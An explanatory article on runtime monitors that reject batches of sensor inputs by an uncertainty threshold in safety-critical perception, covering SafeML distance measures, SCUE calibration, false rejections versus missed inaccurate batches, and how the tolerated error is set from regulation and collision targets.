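# Rejecting Batches by an Uncertainty Threshold in Safety-Critical Perception: False Rejections and Missed Inaccurate Batches

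## What it means to reject a batch

Batch rejection is a safeguard for machine-learning systems that interpret camera images or other sensor data. Separate software estimates how unreliable the system's answers are on a group of recent inputs, and discards the whole group if the estimate passes a fixed limit. The vehicle or machine then switches to a fallback, such as a lower speed or a human operator. The safeguard can mistakenly discard a group on which the answers were good, or let through a group full of errors. Lowering the limit makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer.

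### The classifier and its missing labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Developers train a neural network to do this by feeding it many images with the right answers, or labels, and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. For a new image, the network produces one number per class, and the softmax function then scales these numbers so that they add up to one. The class with the highest number is the answer, and engineers commonly read that number as the classifier's confidence. For example, a blurred speed-limit sign might yield 0.48 for "80 km/h", 0.45 for "30 km/h" and very little for any other class. The answer is then "80 km/h", with a confidence of 0.48.

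Much of the research on traffic signs uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues compiled from about ten hours of daytime video of German roads (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It holds 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes, with thirty images of each sign taken as the car passed it. Human annotators labelled the images. A quarter of them (12,630) form the test set, which is used to score finished classifiers. All images of one physical sign are on the same side of the split, because near-identical images on both sides would have inflated the scores. People classified 98.84% of the test images correctly on average, and the best individual reached 99.22%. A committee of neural networks reached 99.46%, and the top entry on the public leaderboard, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, stands at 99.71%.

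Those scores hold for images much like the ones in the training set, taken in daylight with the same camera in the same country. A car in service also drives at night and in fog, and it passes signs that the benchmark leaves out. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a collection of computer-generated sign images, covers 211 German classes, including the 43 in GTSRB. A classifier with only those 43 outputs cannot answer "none of these", so it will misclassify any sign from the other 168 classes. Any difference between the training data and the data met in operation is called distribution shift.

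Wrong answers can be counted on a benchmark because the images are labelled, but no labels are available while a car is driving. The GTSRB annotators worked from recorded video, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice in industry. Companies store frames while a system runs and label them afterwards, usually by hand, to retrain the model. These labels help improve the next version of the classifier, but they come too late to catch an error as a car approaches a sign.

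A runtime monitor is meant to fill this gap. It runs alongside the classifier, checks for evidence that the answers have become unreliable, and triggers a corrective action when it finds some. Ferreira and colleagues say a monitor should keep the system out of dangerous states, leave the system available for use, and fit within the time and hardware on board. The first two requirements conflict, because a monitor that rejected every input would prevent every misread sign but would in effect leave the car with no sign recogniser.

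### Rejecting one input at a time

The older and simpler practice is to judge each input separately. Its classic form is Chow's reject option, an optimum rejection rule that C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, the classifier answers with the most probable class if that class's probability reaches a threshold, and gives no answer otherwise. With a threshold of 0.51, the blurred sign above would get no answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the rule back to a 1957 paper by Chow and presents it as the best response to a fixed penalty for abstaining.

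Chow proved that the rule gives the best available trade-off between errors and rejections, but the proof assumes that the class probabilities are known exactly, and in practice they are estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that a single threshold can then fall short of the optimum, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. They also pointed out that, whatever the thresholds, some correct answers get rejected along with the wrong ones as the rejection rate rises.

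Coverage and selective risk describe how such a classifier performs. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which for a classifier usually means the share it gets wrong. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) states the aim in two equivalent ways: minimise the risk while keeping enough coverage, or maximise coverage for a given target risk. Developers can also fix the coverage first and then find the threshold that delivers it, a step that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls coverage-calibration.

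In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported that the committee of networks that beat the human volunteers on GTSRB made 68 errors on 12,569 test images, an error rate of 0.54%. Rejecting the 1% of images with a confidence below 0.51 reduced coverage to 99% and lowered the error rate on the remaining images, the selective risk, to 0.24%. This removed about 126 images and reduced the number of errors from 68 to about 30, so about 38 of the rejected answers were wrong and about 88 were right.

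To get down to a single error, Cireşan and colleagues had to reject every image with a confidence below 0.94, which was 6.67% of the images. This second step removed about 29 more errors but also discarded nearly 700 more correct answers. That is more than twenty correct answers discarded for each error caught, compared with a little over two in the first step.

This example is favourable because the network's wrong answers mostly came with low confidence, which a confidence threshold needs in order to work, and because the test images came from the same drives as the training images. Neither condition is guaranteed. Ferreira and colleagues note that softmax outputs were never designed as meaningful probabilities and are often too high. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* that a confidence threshold by definition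 cannot catch a wrong answer given with high confidence, and those are the errors a vehicle is most likely to act on.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly belong to several classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The blurred sign is ambiguous, while a sign from outside the 43 classes is novel. An ordinary classifier's confidence can point to ambiguity but is a poor guide to novelty, because the classifier learns to tell its classes apart and learns little about which images are common or rare. To detect novelty, a monitor has to compare the inputs themselves with the training data.

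### From single inputs to batches

Such a comparison is easier with a group of images than with one, because a distribution describes how often each value occurs, and a single image supplies only one value for a property such as brightness. One dark image proves little, since a sign under a bridge can be dark at noon. Fifty dark images of different signs suggest, even without labels, that the images were taken at night, and GTSRB contains no night driving.

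*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure for SafeML, a family of monitors built on such comparisons. The monitor stores incoming samples until it has enough to compute a reliable statistical distance, which measures how much their distribution differs from that of the training data. If the distance is clearly too large, the system takes an alternative action.

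Errors also tend to occur in groups, which is arguably a second reason for judging them in batches. On GTSRB, Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single physical right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning committee's errors. The committee failed on images so over-exposed that the sign's yellow centre had mostly vanished. Low sun, fog or a dirty lens can similarly spoil the images from a whole stretch of driving.

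Judging a whole batch is less precise than judging each answer. If ten answers in a batch of fifty are wrong, rejecting the batch discards forty correct answers, while accepting it lets all ten errors through with no indication of which they are. The monitor also has to wait for the batch to fill.

Judging whether such a decision is right requires four terms. The inaccuracy of a batch is the share of its inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which can be known only with the true labels. The tolerated error, t, is the highest inaccuracy the system's designers will accept, and a batch above it counts as an inaccurate batch. The uncertainty score is the monitor's estimate, made without labels, of how unreliable the classifier is on the batch. The rejection threshold, τ, is the score above which the monitor rejects the batch. Because the tolerated error is a requirement on the system and the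 rejection threshold is a setting of the monitor, choosing one does not determine the other. Chow's rule uses a confidence threshold instead, so it rejects what falls below the threshold.

After a rejection, the system uses a fallback. A car that rejects its sign recogniser's output might slow down, take the speed limit from map data or alert the driver. Ferreira and colleagues list more general options, including a backup sensor, software that removes haze from the image, and a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect component. They warn that the common defaults can also be hazardous. Handing control back to a human driver is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. An unnecessary rejection can therefore be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

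### Four outcomes and two rates

A batch is either within the tolerated error or above it, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts for each outcome, for a monitor that has checked 200 batches of 50 images. The tolerated error is 10%, so a batch is acceptable with up to five wrong answers and inaccurate with six or more.

| | Batch within the tolerated error | Inaccurate batch |
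|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | Correct acceptance: 162 | Missed batch: 4 |
| Monitor rejects | False rejection: 18 | Correct rejection: 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 |

Each kind of mistake has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- False rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all batches within the tolerated error = 18 ÷ 180 = 10%.
- Miss rate = missed batches ÷ all inaccurate batches = 4 ÷ 20 = 20%.

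The monitor's error rates are easy to confuse with the shares of its rejections and acceptances that are mistaken. Of the 34 batches it rejected, 18 were acceptable, so more than half of its rejections were mistaken even though its false rejection rate is only 10%, because acceptable batches are nine times as common as inaccurate ones. Of the 166 batches it accepted, 4 were inaccurate, or 2.4%. This 2.4% is the batch-level counterpart of selective risk, and it depends heavily on driving conditions. If fog made half of the 200 batches inaccurate, and the monitor still rejected 10% of acceptable batches and accepted 20% of inaccurate ones, it would accept 90 acceptable batches and 20 inaccurate ones. The inaccurate share of accepted batches would then rise from 2.4% to 18%.

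The overall share of correct decisions is even less useful. The monitor in the table decided wrongly on 22 of 200 batches. A monitor that accepted everything would have been wrong on only 20, but it would have missed every inaccurate batch. Ferreira and colleagues also warn about using accuracy as a measure when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other.

Filling in such a table requires labels. In operation, an engineer can count how many batches the monitor accepts and rejects, but not how many of them are accurate. Both rates must therefore be measured on labelled data, and they apply on the road only to the extent that the test batches resemble what the car will encounter there.

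The terms "false positive" and "false negative", common in the literature, can mean opposite things depending on what counts as "positive". For Ferreira and colleagues, a positive is a rejection, so a false positive is a false rejection and a false negative is a missed inaccurate batch. In work on selective prediction, the function that decides what to keep usually returns 1 for "accept", so readers may take a positive to mean an acceptance. Scholz and colleagues call a suspected fault "positive" but then invert their function to match the earlier literature, so their paper contains both conventions.

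The ambiguity can change the practical advice. Farhad and colleagues suggest that the distance measures which reject the fewest batches may suit situations where a false negative is much worse than a false positive. This makes sense if "positive" means acceptance, because a false negative is then a good batch thrown away. But if "positive" means an alarm, a false negative is a missed inaccurate batch, and following the suggestion would mean using the most lenient monitor where a miss would do the most harm.

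## How a batch gets an uncertainty score

SafeML assumes that a classifier makes more errors as its inputs differ more from the training data. This is true often enough to be useful, but when it isn't, the monitor rejects accurate batches or misses inaccurate ones.

### SafeML step by step

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed the method for classifiers in general and tried it on small artificial datasets and on simulated network traffic containing attacks. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, then adapted it to traffic signs. Later uses listed in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) include object detection for robots and the inspection of wind turbine blades by drone. The procedure has five steps:

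1. Before deployment, developers train the classifier on trusted, labelled data and check its accuracy.
2. For each class, they store how the values of each feature are distributed in the training data. A feature is any number computed from an input, such as the brightness of one pixel.
3. In operation, the monitor collects unlabelled inputs in a buffer until it has a full batch.
4. It groups these inputs by the class that the classifier assigned to them, and compares each feature's distribution with the stored one.
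5. If the distance is small, the system uses the classifier's answers. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more inputs. If it is far too large, the system turns to a fallback, such as the driver or a remote operator.

Grouping images by assigned class helps expose misclassifications. If the classifier mistakes an "80" sign for a "30", the monitor compares that image with the stored "30" signs, where it looks out of place. But each group needs enough images for a comparison, and GTSRB has 43 classes, so a batch of 50 has little more than one image per class on average.

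In the traffic-sign version, each pixel's value in each of three colours was a feature, so a 30-by-30-pixel image had 2,700 features. The monitor compares the pixel at one position across many images, so the signs have to be in the same place in each. Two samples from the same source also differ somewhat by chance, so Aslansefat and colleagues calculated a p-value for each distance, which is the probability of a distance at least that large if nothing had changed. They estimated it by drawing random samples 1,000 times, and ignored any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more. This removes much of the noise, but about 135 of the 2,700 comparisons would still pass the test by chance alone.

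### Measuring the distance

Most of SafeML's distances compare empirical cumulative distribution functions. For any value x, this function gives the share of a sample that is at or below x. Suppose that a feature takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the training data and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in a batch. The two functions then compare as follows:

| x | Share of training values at or below x | Share of batch values at or below x | Gap |
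|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, here 0.4. In symbols, it is the maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|, where F is the training function and G is the batch function. It lies between 0 and 1. If the two sets of values don't overlap, the distance is 1 however far apart they are, so a batch with values 6 to 10 and a batch with values 106 to 110 get the same distance.

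Other measures use more of the information in the two curves. Dowd (2020), in *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic*, sets out the first three below and introduces the fourth:

- **Cramér–von Mises** adds up the gaps at all the observed values, so it responds to many moderate differences as well as to one large one. Dowd adds the gaps as they are, while the more usual form, given in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026), squares them first.
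- **Anderson–Darling** adds up the same gaps but gives more weight to those among the lowest and highest values, where the curves vary less by chance.
- **Wasserstein** is the area between the two curves, so it responds to how far the values have moved. It is 2 in the example above, 5 for the batch with values 6 to 10, and 105 for the batch with values 106 to 110.
- **DTS** is also an area between the curves, with more weight on the extremes.
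- **Epps–Singleton** responds to differences in the average sine and cosine of the values, which depend on the overall shape of the distribution. Epps and Singleton introduced it in *An omnibus test for the two-sample problem using the empirical characteristic function* (1986). According to the documentation of SciPy's *epps_singleton_2samp*, they recommend at least 25 observations per sample for continuous data.

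The choice of measure affects which batches stand out. In Dowd's simulations with 50 values per sample, Kolmogorov–Smirnov detected a shifted average less often than the other three older measures or DTS. When only the spread changed, DTS did best of the five. The simulations tested how well each measure detects a difference in the data, regardless of whether that difference would affect a classifier.

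SafeML applies all of these measures to one feature at a time. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) explains that methods based on cumulative distributions are less common for many features at once because the joint distribution is hard to estimate. A monitor can average the distances over all features instead, but the average can stay low even when one feature changes a lot. If ten features have a distance of 0.1 and an eleventh has 0.9, the average is only 0.17. A change in how two features combine can be missed entirely, because each feature may look normal on its own.

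### From a distance to an estimated share of errors

The Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE), which Farhad and colleagues proposed in 2023, converts the distance into an expected inaccuracy. This is useful because an engineer cannot tell from a distance of 0.4 alone how many of 50 answers are likely to be wrong. "Scope compliance" refers to whether the system is working in the conditions its developers designed it for.

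Farhad and colleagues built their version for GTSRB. Individual pixels made poor features, so they used 100 values from the last layer of the sign classifier. They reduced these with principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. Eleven components preserved at least 85% of it. These features separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly than pixels did and made the calculation faster, but they also make the monitor depend on the network it checks. If the network turns a fogged sign into the same internal values as a clear sign of another class, the monitor has little to detect.

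Farhad and colleagues next built a calibration set with many images the classifier got wrong. The classifier had reached 99.6% accuracy on clean validation images, which left very few errors to learn from. They therefore took a random half of the test images and added artificial fog to a quarter of them, frost to another quarter, and both to the rest.

Their algorithm groups labelled images of this kind into batches with a controlled share of errors. For example, with batches of 50 images and ten equal steps, the first batch would contain 50 misclassified images, the second 45, and so on down to none. The calibration set then covers every level of inaccuracy, including levels that ordinary driving would rarely produce.

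For each batch, the researchers measured the distance on every feature and averaged the results. They then fitted a curve relating this average to the batch's known inaccuracy. A quadratic curve was adequate for the measures based on cumulative distributions. For Epps–Singleton they chose a logarithmic curve, a·log(x + b) + c, where x is the distance and a, b and c are fitted to the calibration data. The curve has to rise throughout the range in use, since a greater distance should never lower the score. A quadratic curve does not guarantee this, because it changes direction at its turning point.

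Finally, SCUE clips the result. A distance below the smallest one seen in calibration gives a score of 0, and a distance above the largest gives a score of 1. (The formula in the paper has one inequality the wrong way round, but the text describes the rule correctly.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the calibration distances ran from 0.1 to 0.5 and the fitted curve was 4x². A new batch at a distance of 0.3 would score 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so about 18 of its 50 answers are probably wrong. A batch at 0.08, below the calibration range, would score 0, and a batch at 0.6, above it, would score 1. Neither score is certain to match the batch's actual error rate. A score of 0 means only that the batch resembles the training data more closely than any calibration batch did, and the classifier may still have misread some of its images.

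The score of 0.36 is an estimated share of errors, but it is easy to misread as a 36% probability that the batch is inaccurate. Suppose the tolerated error is 40%, or 20 wrong answers out of 50. The probability that the batch exceeds this limit depends on how widely true inaccuracies scatter around the curve. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04, the probability is about 16%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 42%. SCUE gives the same score in both cases and no measure of the scatter. In their introduction, Farhad and colleagues confusingly describe the score as a likelihood of out-of-distribution samples, although they fit it to inaccuracy.

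The published figures leave the width of the scatter unclear. For the logarithmic curve, Farhad and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.33, which would mean that scores are typically wrong by about a third of the whole scale. They also report an R² of 0.81, which indicates a good fit. But a least-squares fit with that R² cannot have an error above about 0.22 when the quantity lies between 0 and 1, so the two figures probably refer to different scales or different data.

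The way the calibration batches are mixed raises two further problems. The first is that part of the relationship between distance and inaccuracy follows arithmetically from the mixing. Suppose that the correctly classified images match the training data exactly and the misclassified ones lie at a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.4 from it. Apart from chance variation, a batch with half its images misclassified will then lie at 0.2, and a batch with a quarter misclassified at 0.1. The curve therefore describes what happens as one type of image replaces another. Real fog affects every image in a batch, including those the classifier still classifies correctly, so it can raise the distance without a matching rise in inaccuracy.

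The other problem is that calibration gives every level of inaccuracy equal weight, whereas most batches on a normal drive contain few errors. A batch at an intermediate distance is therefore more likely than in calibration to look unusual but be well classified, so its score will tend to be too high. This may partly explain why the scores usually led to more rejections than necessary in Farhad and colleagues' experiment.

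### Evidence that distance tracks errors

The theoretical case for the premise is incomplete. Aslansefat and colleagues started in 2020 from a formula for a classifier that separates two classes with a single cut-off and makes more errors when their distributions overlap more. They then used the same kind of distance to compare training data with new data, but new data can move away from the training data without moving towards the cut-off. For example, a classifier might label a scene "day" if its brightness is above 50. If daytime scenes shift from a brightness of 60–80 to 90–110, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance reaches its maximum of 1, but the classifier still labels them all correctly.

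In the same paper's experiments, the method worked better for four good classifiers than for a bad one, which is the one a safety monitor would need to catch. The bad one was a linear classifier on XOR, a dataset whose two classes no straight line can separate. Its accuracy averaged 59% and was 51% in the worst of ten test rounds, but the five estimates based on cumulative distributions ranged from 76% to 99%. For the other four classifiers, whose worst rounds were all above 97%, the estimates ranged from 91% to almost 100%. The estimates for XOR were likely too high because its classes depend on how the two features combine, which comparing one feature at a time cannot detect.

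This work plots distance against accuracy for the network traffic, but its correlation coefficients relate distance to the type of traffic, not to the classifier's accuracy. Later papers still cite it as having shown that distance and accuracy are negatively correlated.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tested the premise more directly in *Keep your Distance*. They trained three classifiers on data from a driving simulator and measured how far the correctly and the wrongly classified samples each lay from the training data. By the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the wrongly classified samples were three to four times as far away. For example, the average distance for a nearest-neighbour classifier was 0.083 for the wrongly classified samples and 0.019 for the correctly classified ones. There were far fewer wrongly classified samples, and small sets of samples tend to lie further away by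 chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison at a range of sample sizes. The wrongly classified samples were still further away at every size.

They found a similar separation on GTSRB, though under favourable conditions. Their classifier was 99.73% accurate and made too few errors to study, so they left one class of sign out of its training, which reduced the accuracy to 97.5%. Most of the errors then came from signs of the omitted class. The result shows that the distance can reveal novel signs, but it is weaker evidence that the distance can reveal when the network misreads familiar ones. In the simulator, the monitor separated good from bad batches much less well for a "dangerous" driver, who ignored all traffic signs and drove 30% above the speed limit, than for a "moderate" one.

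An offshoot for classifiers that run on quantum computers adds little support. In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) found a correlation of at most 0.54 between distance and accuracy. They had only four datasets and caution that the result is not statistically significant. The correlation was also positive, so larger distances went with higher accuracy, although their distance compared right answers with wrong ones and did not involve the training data.

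### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that monitors often treat two different properties as one. An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data, and out-of-model-scope if the classifier gets it wrong. The second property depends on the classifier, since another network may classify the same image correctly.

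Unfamiliar inputs and classification errors do not always coincide. A classifier may correctly read an unusually bright sign although it never saw one like it in training. A monitor that rejects such images makes the system less available without making it safer. A classifier can also fail on an image that looks ordinary, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar inputs will accept the error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data contain such cases. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

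(The term "out-of-model-scope" has a second meaning in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), where it describes inputs that fail to produce the internal features on which the model's output relies.)

To see how much the distinction matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Their tests combined three ordinary image collections with 27 sets of unfamiliar or altered images and two types of network. The detector rejected every image from the 27 sets and accepted every image from the ordinary test sets. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. The share was larger when the images had been blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately manipulated to deceive the network. In those tests, it also rejected many images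 that the classifier had classified correctly. Better detection of distribution shift could not have prevented either kind of mistake, because the detection was already perfect.

The objection is weaker for batches than for single images, because a batch monitor only has to give higher scores to batches with more wrong answers, without identifying which answers are wrong. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this when they suggest that a *set* of images could count as out-of-distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit, which is close to the definition of an inaccurate batch. One of their examples also fits SafeML's premise well. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the set by factors of two, three and four.

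That example involves one kind of change at increasing strength. A car encounters many kinds, and the same amount of shift may reduce accuracy by very different amounts depending on the kind. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this, using a network trained to locate runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. Its shift monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training data. The monitor worked on the same principle as SafeML but judged images one at a time. The researchers tested it on 2,212 images, first unaltered and then with various corruptions. The table shows some of the results, with rejection rates added up from the published figures.

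| Test images | Images on which the network made an error | Images the monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 19.1% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 94.7% |
| Mild random noise | 31.9% | 99.8% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Severe brightening | 60.5% | 100.0% |

Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, but the monitor rejected hardly any more images than it had without corruption. It rejected almost every image under mild noise, which did less harm. A different set of features might have picked up the blur, but the results show why a curve fitted to one kind of shift can mislead on another. A curve calibrated on noise would map a large shift to an error rate of about a third, and would not detect the higher error rate under blur, because the blur caused almost no measurable shift. Aslansefat and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2020, when they listed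 classifiers that withstand a shift among the limits of their method.

### A test on leukaemia samples

In a medical study, the premise held for one real shift and failed for another. The classifier in *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a leukaemia patient has a mutation in the *NPM1* gene. Its input comes from flow cytometry, which records how individual cells scatter light and fluoresce. The researchers represented each patient by 1,000 cells, with seven measurements per cell. These cells serve as a batch, but the classifier gives one answer for the whole group, so that answer is either right or wrong.

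The classifier was trained on data from 172 patients treated in Bordeaux in 2019 and 2020. Legrand and colleagues tested it on two other groups: 156 patients who had gone through the same laboratory procedure between 2013 and 2018, and 242 patients who had gone through a different procedure with different fluorescent dyes. The classifier was right for 84% of the first group and 79% of the second.

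For each patient, the researchers fitted a smooth probability distribution to the cells and compared it with the distribution of the training data. They used the Jeffreys divergence, which is based on how much more probable cells from each distribution are, on average, under their own distribution than under the other. Unlike SafeML's averaged distances, this measure uses all seven measurements together. The researchers set the rejection threshold using labelled data from a fifth of the patients in the two test groups, evaluated it on the rest, and repeated the whole process 20 times.

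Across both groups, the monitor rejected an average of 30.9% of patients. The classifier was wrong for 33% of the rejected patients and 13% of the accepted ones. The score was therefore informative, but two out of three rejections discarded a correct prediction.

Almost all of the benefit came from the group with different dyes. In that group, the monitor accepted about 60% of the correct predictions and about 20% of the wrong ones. For every 100 such patients, it would have rejected roughly 17 of the 21 wrong predictions and about 32 of the 79 correct ones.

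In the group from earlier years, about one prediction in six was wrong. The monitor accepted more than 95% of these wrong predictions and more than 95% of the correct ones. These patients' samples closely resembled the training data, and the classifier's errors had little to do with the remaining differences.

The conditions were also easier than those on the road, because the researchers had labelled examples of both shifts when they set the threshold, while a car that meets an unfamiliar kind of weather has none. Legrand and colleagues advise against using the divergence alone as a decision rule, and propose combining it with the classifier's confidence and quality checks on the sample.

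## How many errors make a batch inaccurate

The leukaemia classifier gives one answer per patient, but the answers for a batch of 50 traffic signs are usually a mixture of right and wrong. The developers must therefore set a limit on errors, called the tolerated error, t, before anyone can judge whether rejecting a batch was a mistake. They must also choose the rejection threshold, τ, and published experiments do not always distinguish the two.

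### Moving one number at a time

Consider six invented batches of 50 images. Their uncertainty scores roughly follow their inaccuracy, with some mistakes in the order.

| Batch | Wrong answers | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 0.05 |
| B | 4 | 8% | 0.22 |
| C | 7 | 14% | 0.12 |
| D | 9 | 18% | 0.30 |
| E | 12 | 24% | 0.18 |
| F | 20 | 40% | 0.45 |

The next table shows what happens to the same six batches under three combinations of t and τ.

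| t | τ | Batches rejected | False rejections | Missed batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | B, D, E, F | B | C |
| 10% | 0.25 | D, F | none | C, E |
| 20% | 0.15 | B, D, E, F | B, D | none |

Only τ changes between the first row and the second. The monitor now accepts B, which removes the false rejection, but it also accepts E, which adds a missed batch.

Only t changes between the first row and the third. The monitor rejects the same four batches, but C no longer counts as a miss and D becomes a false rejection. The miss rate falls from one in four to zero, although a car with this monitor would behave exactly the same. The false rejection rate stays at 50%, because the monitor now rejects two of four acceptable batches instead of one of two. A developer can therefore improve a reported miss rate just by tolerating more errors, and a low miss rate means little to a reader who doesn't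 know t and why it was chosen.

When the score is itself an estimated share of errors, as in SCUE, it is easy to treat τ and t as one number. Farhad and colleagues set both to an arbitrary 0.5 in their 2023 evaluation. With t at 0.5, a batch with 24 of its 50 signs misread counts as good, and a monitor that rejects it has made a false rejection, though few people would want a car to rely on such a batch. Even with a sensible t, setting τ to the same value works well only if the scores are about right. If they are ten percentage points too high, the monitor will reject batches that are well within the tolerated error.

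Farhad and colleagues also suggest varying the acceptance threshold τ with the surroundings, so that a pedestrian detector's monitor would be more sensitive near schools. Fewer errors are tolerable near a school, so developers should lower t first and then τ. If they lowered τ but kept the old t in their evaluation, they would count many of the additional rejections as false.

### Deriving the limit from what the vehicle needs

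European law allows intelligent speed assistance an error of 10% in one test and none in another. This sign-reading system shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or restrains the car. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive of about 400 km, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. In a separate test with at least three different numerical signs, the system must get every one right within two seconds of passing it.

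Neither figure is easy to apply to a car that sets its own speed. The regulation describes these systems as a best-effort aid to a driver who remains responsible, and it does not require them to be capable of self-driving. Its requirements also exclude fog, heavy rain and snow, which are among the conditions a batch monitor is supposed to detect.

Whether a batch counts as inaccurate also depends on what the testers count. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and measured the accuracy of their speed-limit displays both by distance and by changes in the limit, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. An MG ZS showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, but after only 74.3% of the changes. A Tesla Model Y scored nearly 98% by distance and 82.6% by changes, and a BMW i5 scored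 98.4% and 90.3%. With a tolerated error of 10%, all three cars would pass by distance, but only the BMW would pass by changes. By distance, a long stretch of motorway with one correctly displayed limit can outweigh several short stretches with wrong ones.

A batch monitor usually counts images. A camera takes many images of a sign as the car approaches, so one misread sign can add one error to the batch or thirty. A 10% error tolerance is therefore a different requirement depending on whether it applies to images, signs or distance.

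A more principled route starts from the number of collisions that society will accept. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked backwards from such a target for cars that fail to detect a vehicle ahead. A failure to detect causes a collision only in a dangerous situation, such as when the car ahead is braking, so their model multiplies two quantities:

collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × probability of being in a dangerous situation

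Human drivers on German motorways have a collision with severe or fatal injuries about once every 100,000 hours. The probability that a severe error leads to such a collision is about 0.199, estimated from drone recordings of those motorways. To match human drivers, a car may therefore make at most 1 ÷ (100,000 × 0.199) severe errors per hour, or about one every 20,000 hours. To be ten times safer, it may make at most one every 200,000 hours.

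These rates are very different from a tolerated error of 10% of the images in a batch. Most misread images do no harm because other images of the same sign, map data or the traffic situation compensate for them. A derivation of t has to include the size of this effect. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that earlier safety arguments lacked this step. They cite a template in which one claim limits crashes to 89 per million miles and another states that a detector finds the traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't connect the two figures, so nobody can tell whether 87% is enough to meet the crash limit.

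Their own method describes the patterns of errors that would cause a crash in a particular situation, such as a stretch of driving in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. This is very close to the definition of an inaccurate batch with t at about 30%, except that it counts only the errors that matter. For a speed-limit reader, the developers could simulate how many wrong frames it takes before the car adopts a wrong limit, and derive t from the result. They would have to repeat this considerable work for each situation, but they would then have a reason for their choice of t, instead of setting it arbitrarily at 0.5.

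### Equal inaccuracy, unequal danger

Inaccuracy weights every wrong answer equally. A batch with five misread stop signs and a batch with five confused parking signs are both 10% inaccurate, but only the first is likely to send a car into crossing traffic. No value of t can separate the two, so the evaluation must either count the batch with harmless mistakes as inaccurate or tolerate the misread stop signs.

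Whether an error overestimates or underestimates the risk also matters, and Oboril and colleagues separate the two. Misreading a speed limit of 50 km/h as 30 overestimates the risk and may annoy the drivers behind, while misreading 30 as 50 underestimates it and may put the car at 50 km/h outside a school. They also call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the software that plans the car's movements, which a misread parking sign would rarely do in a moving car.

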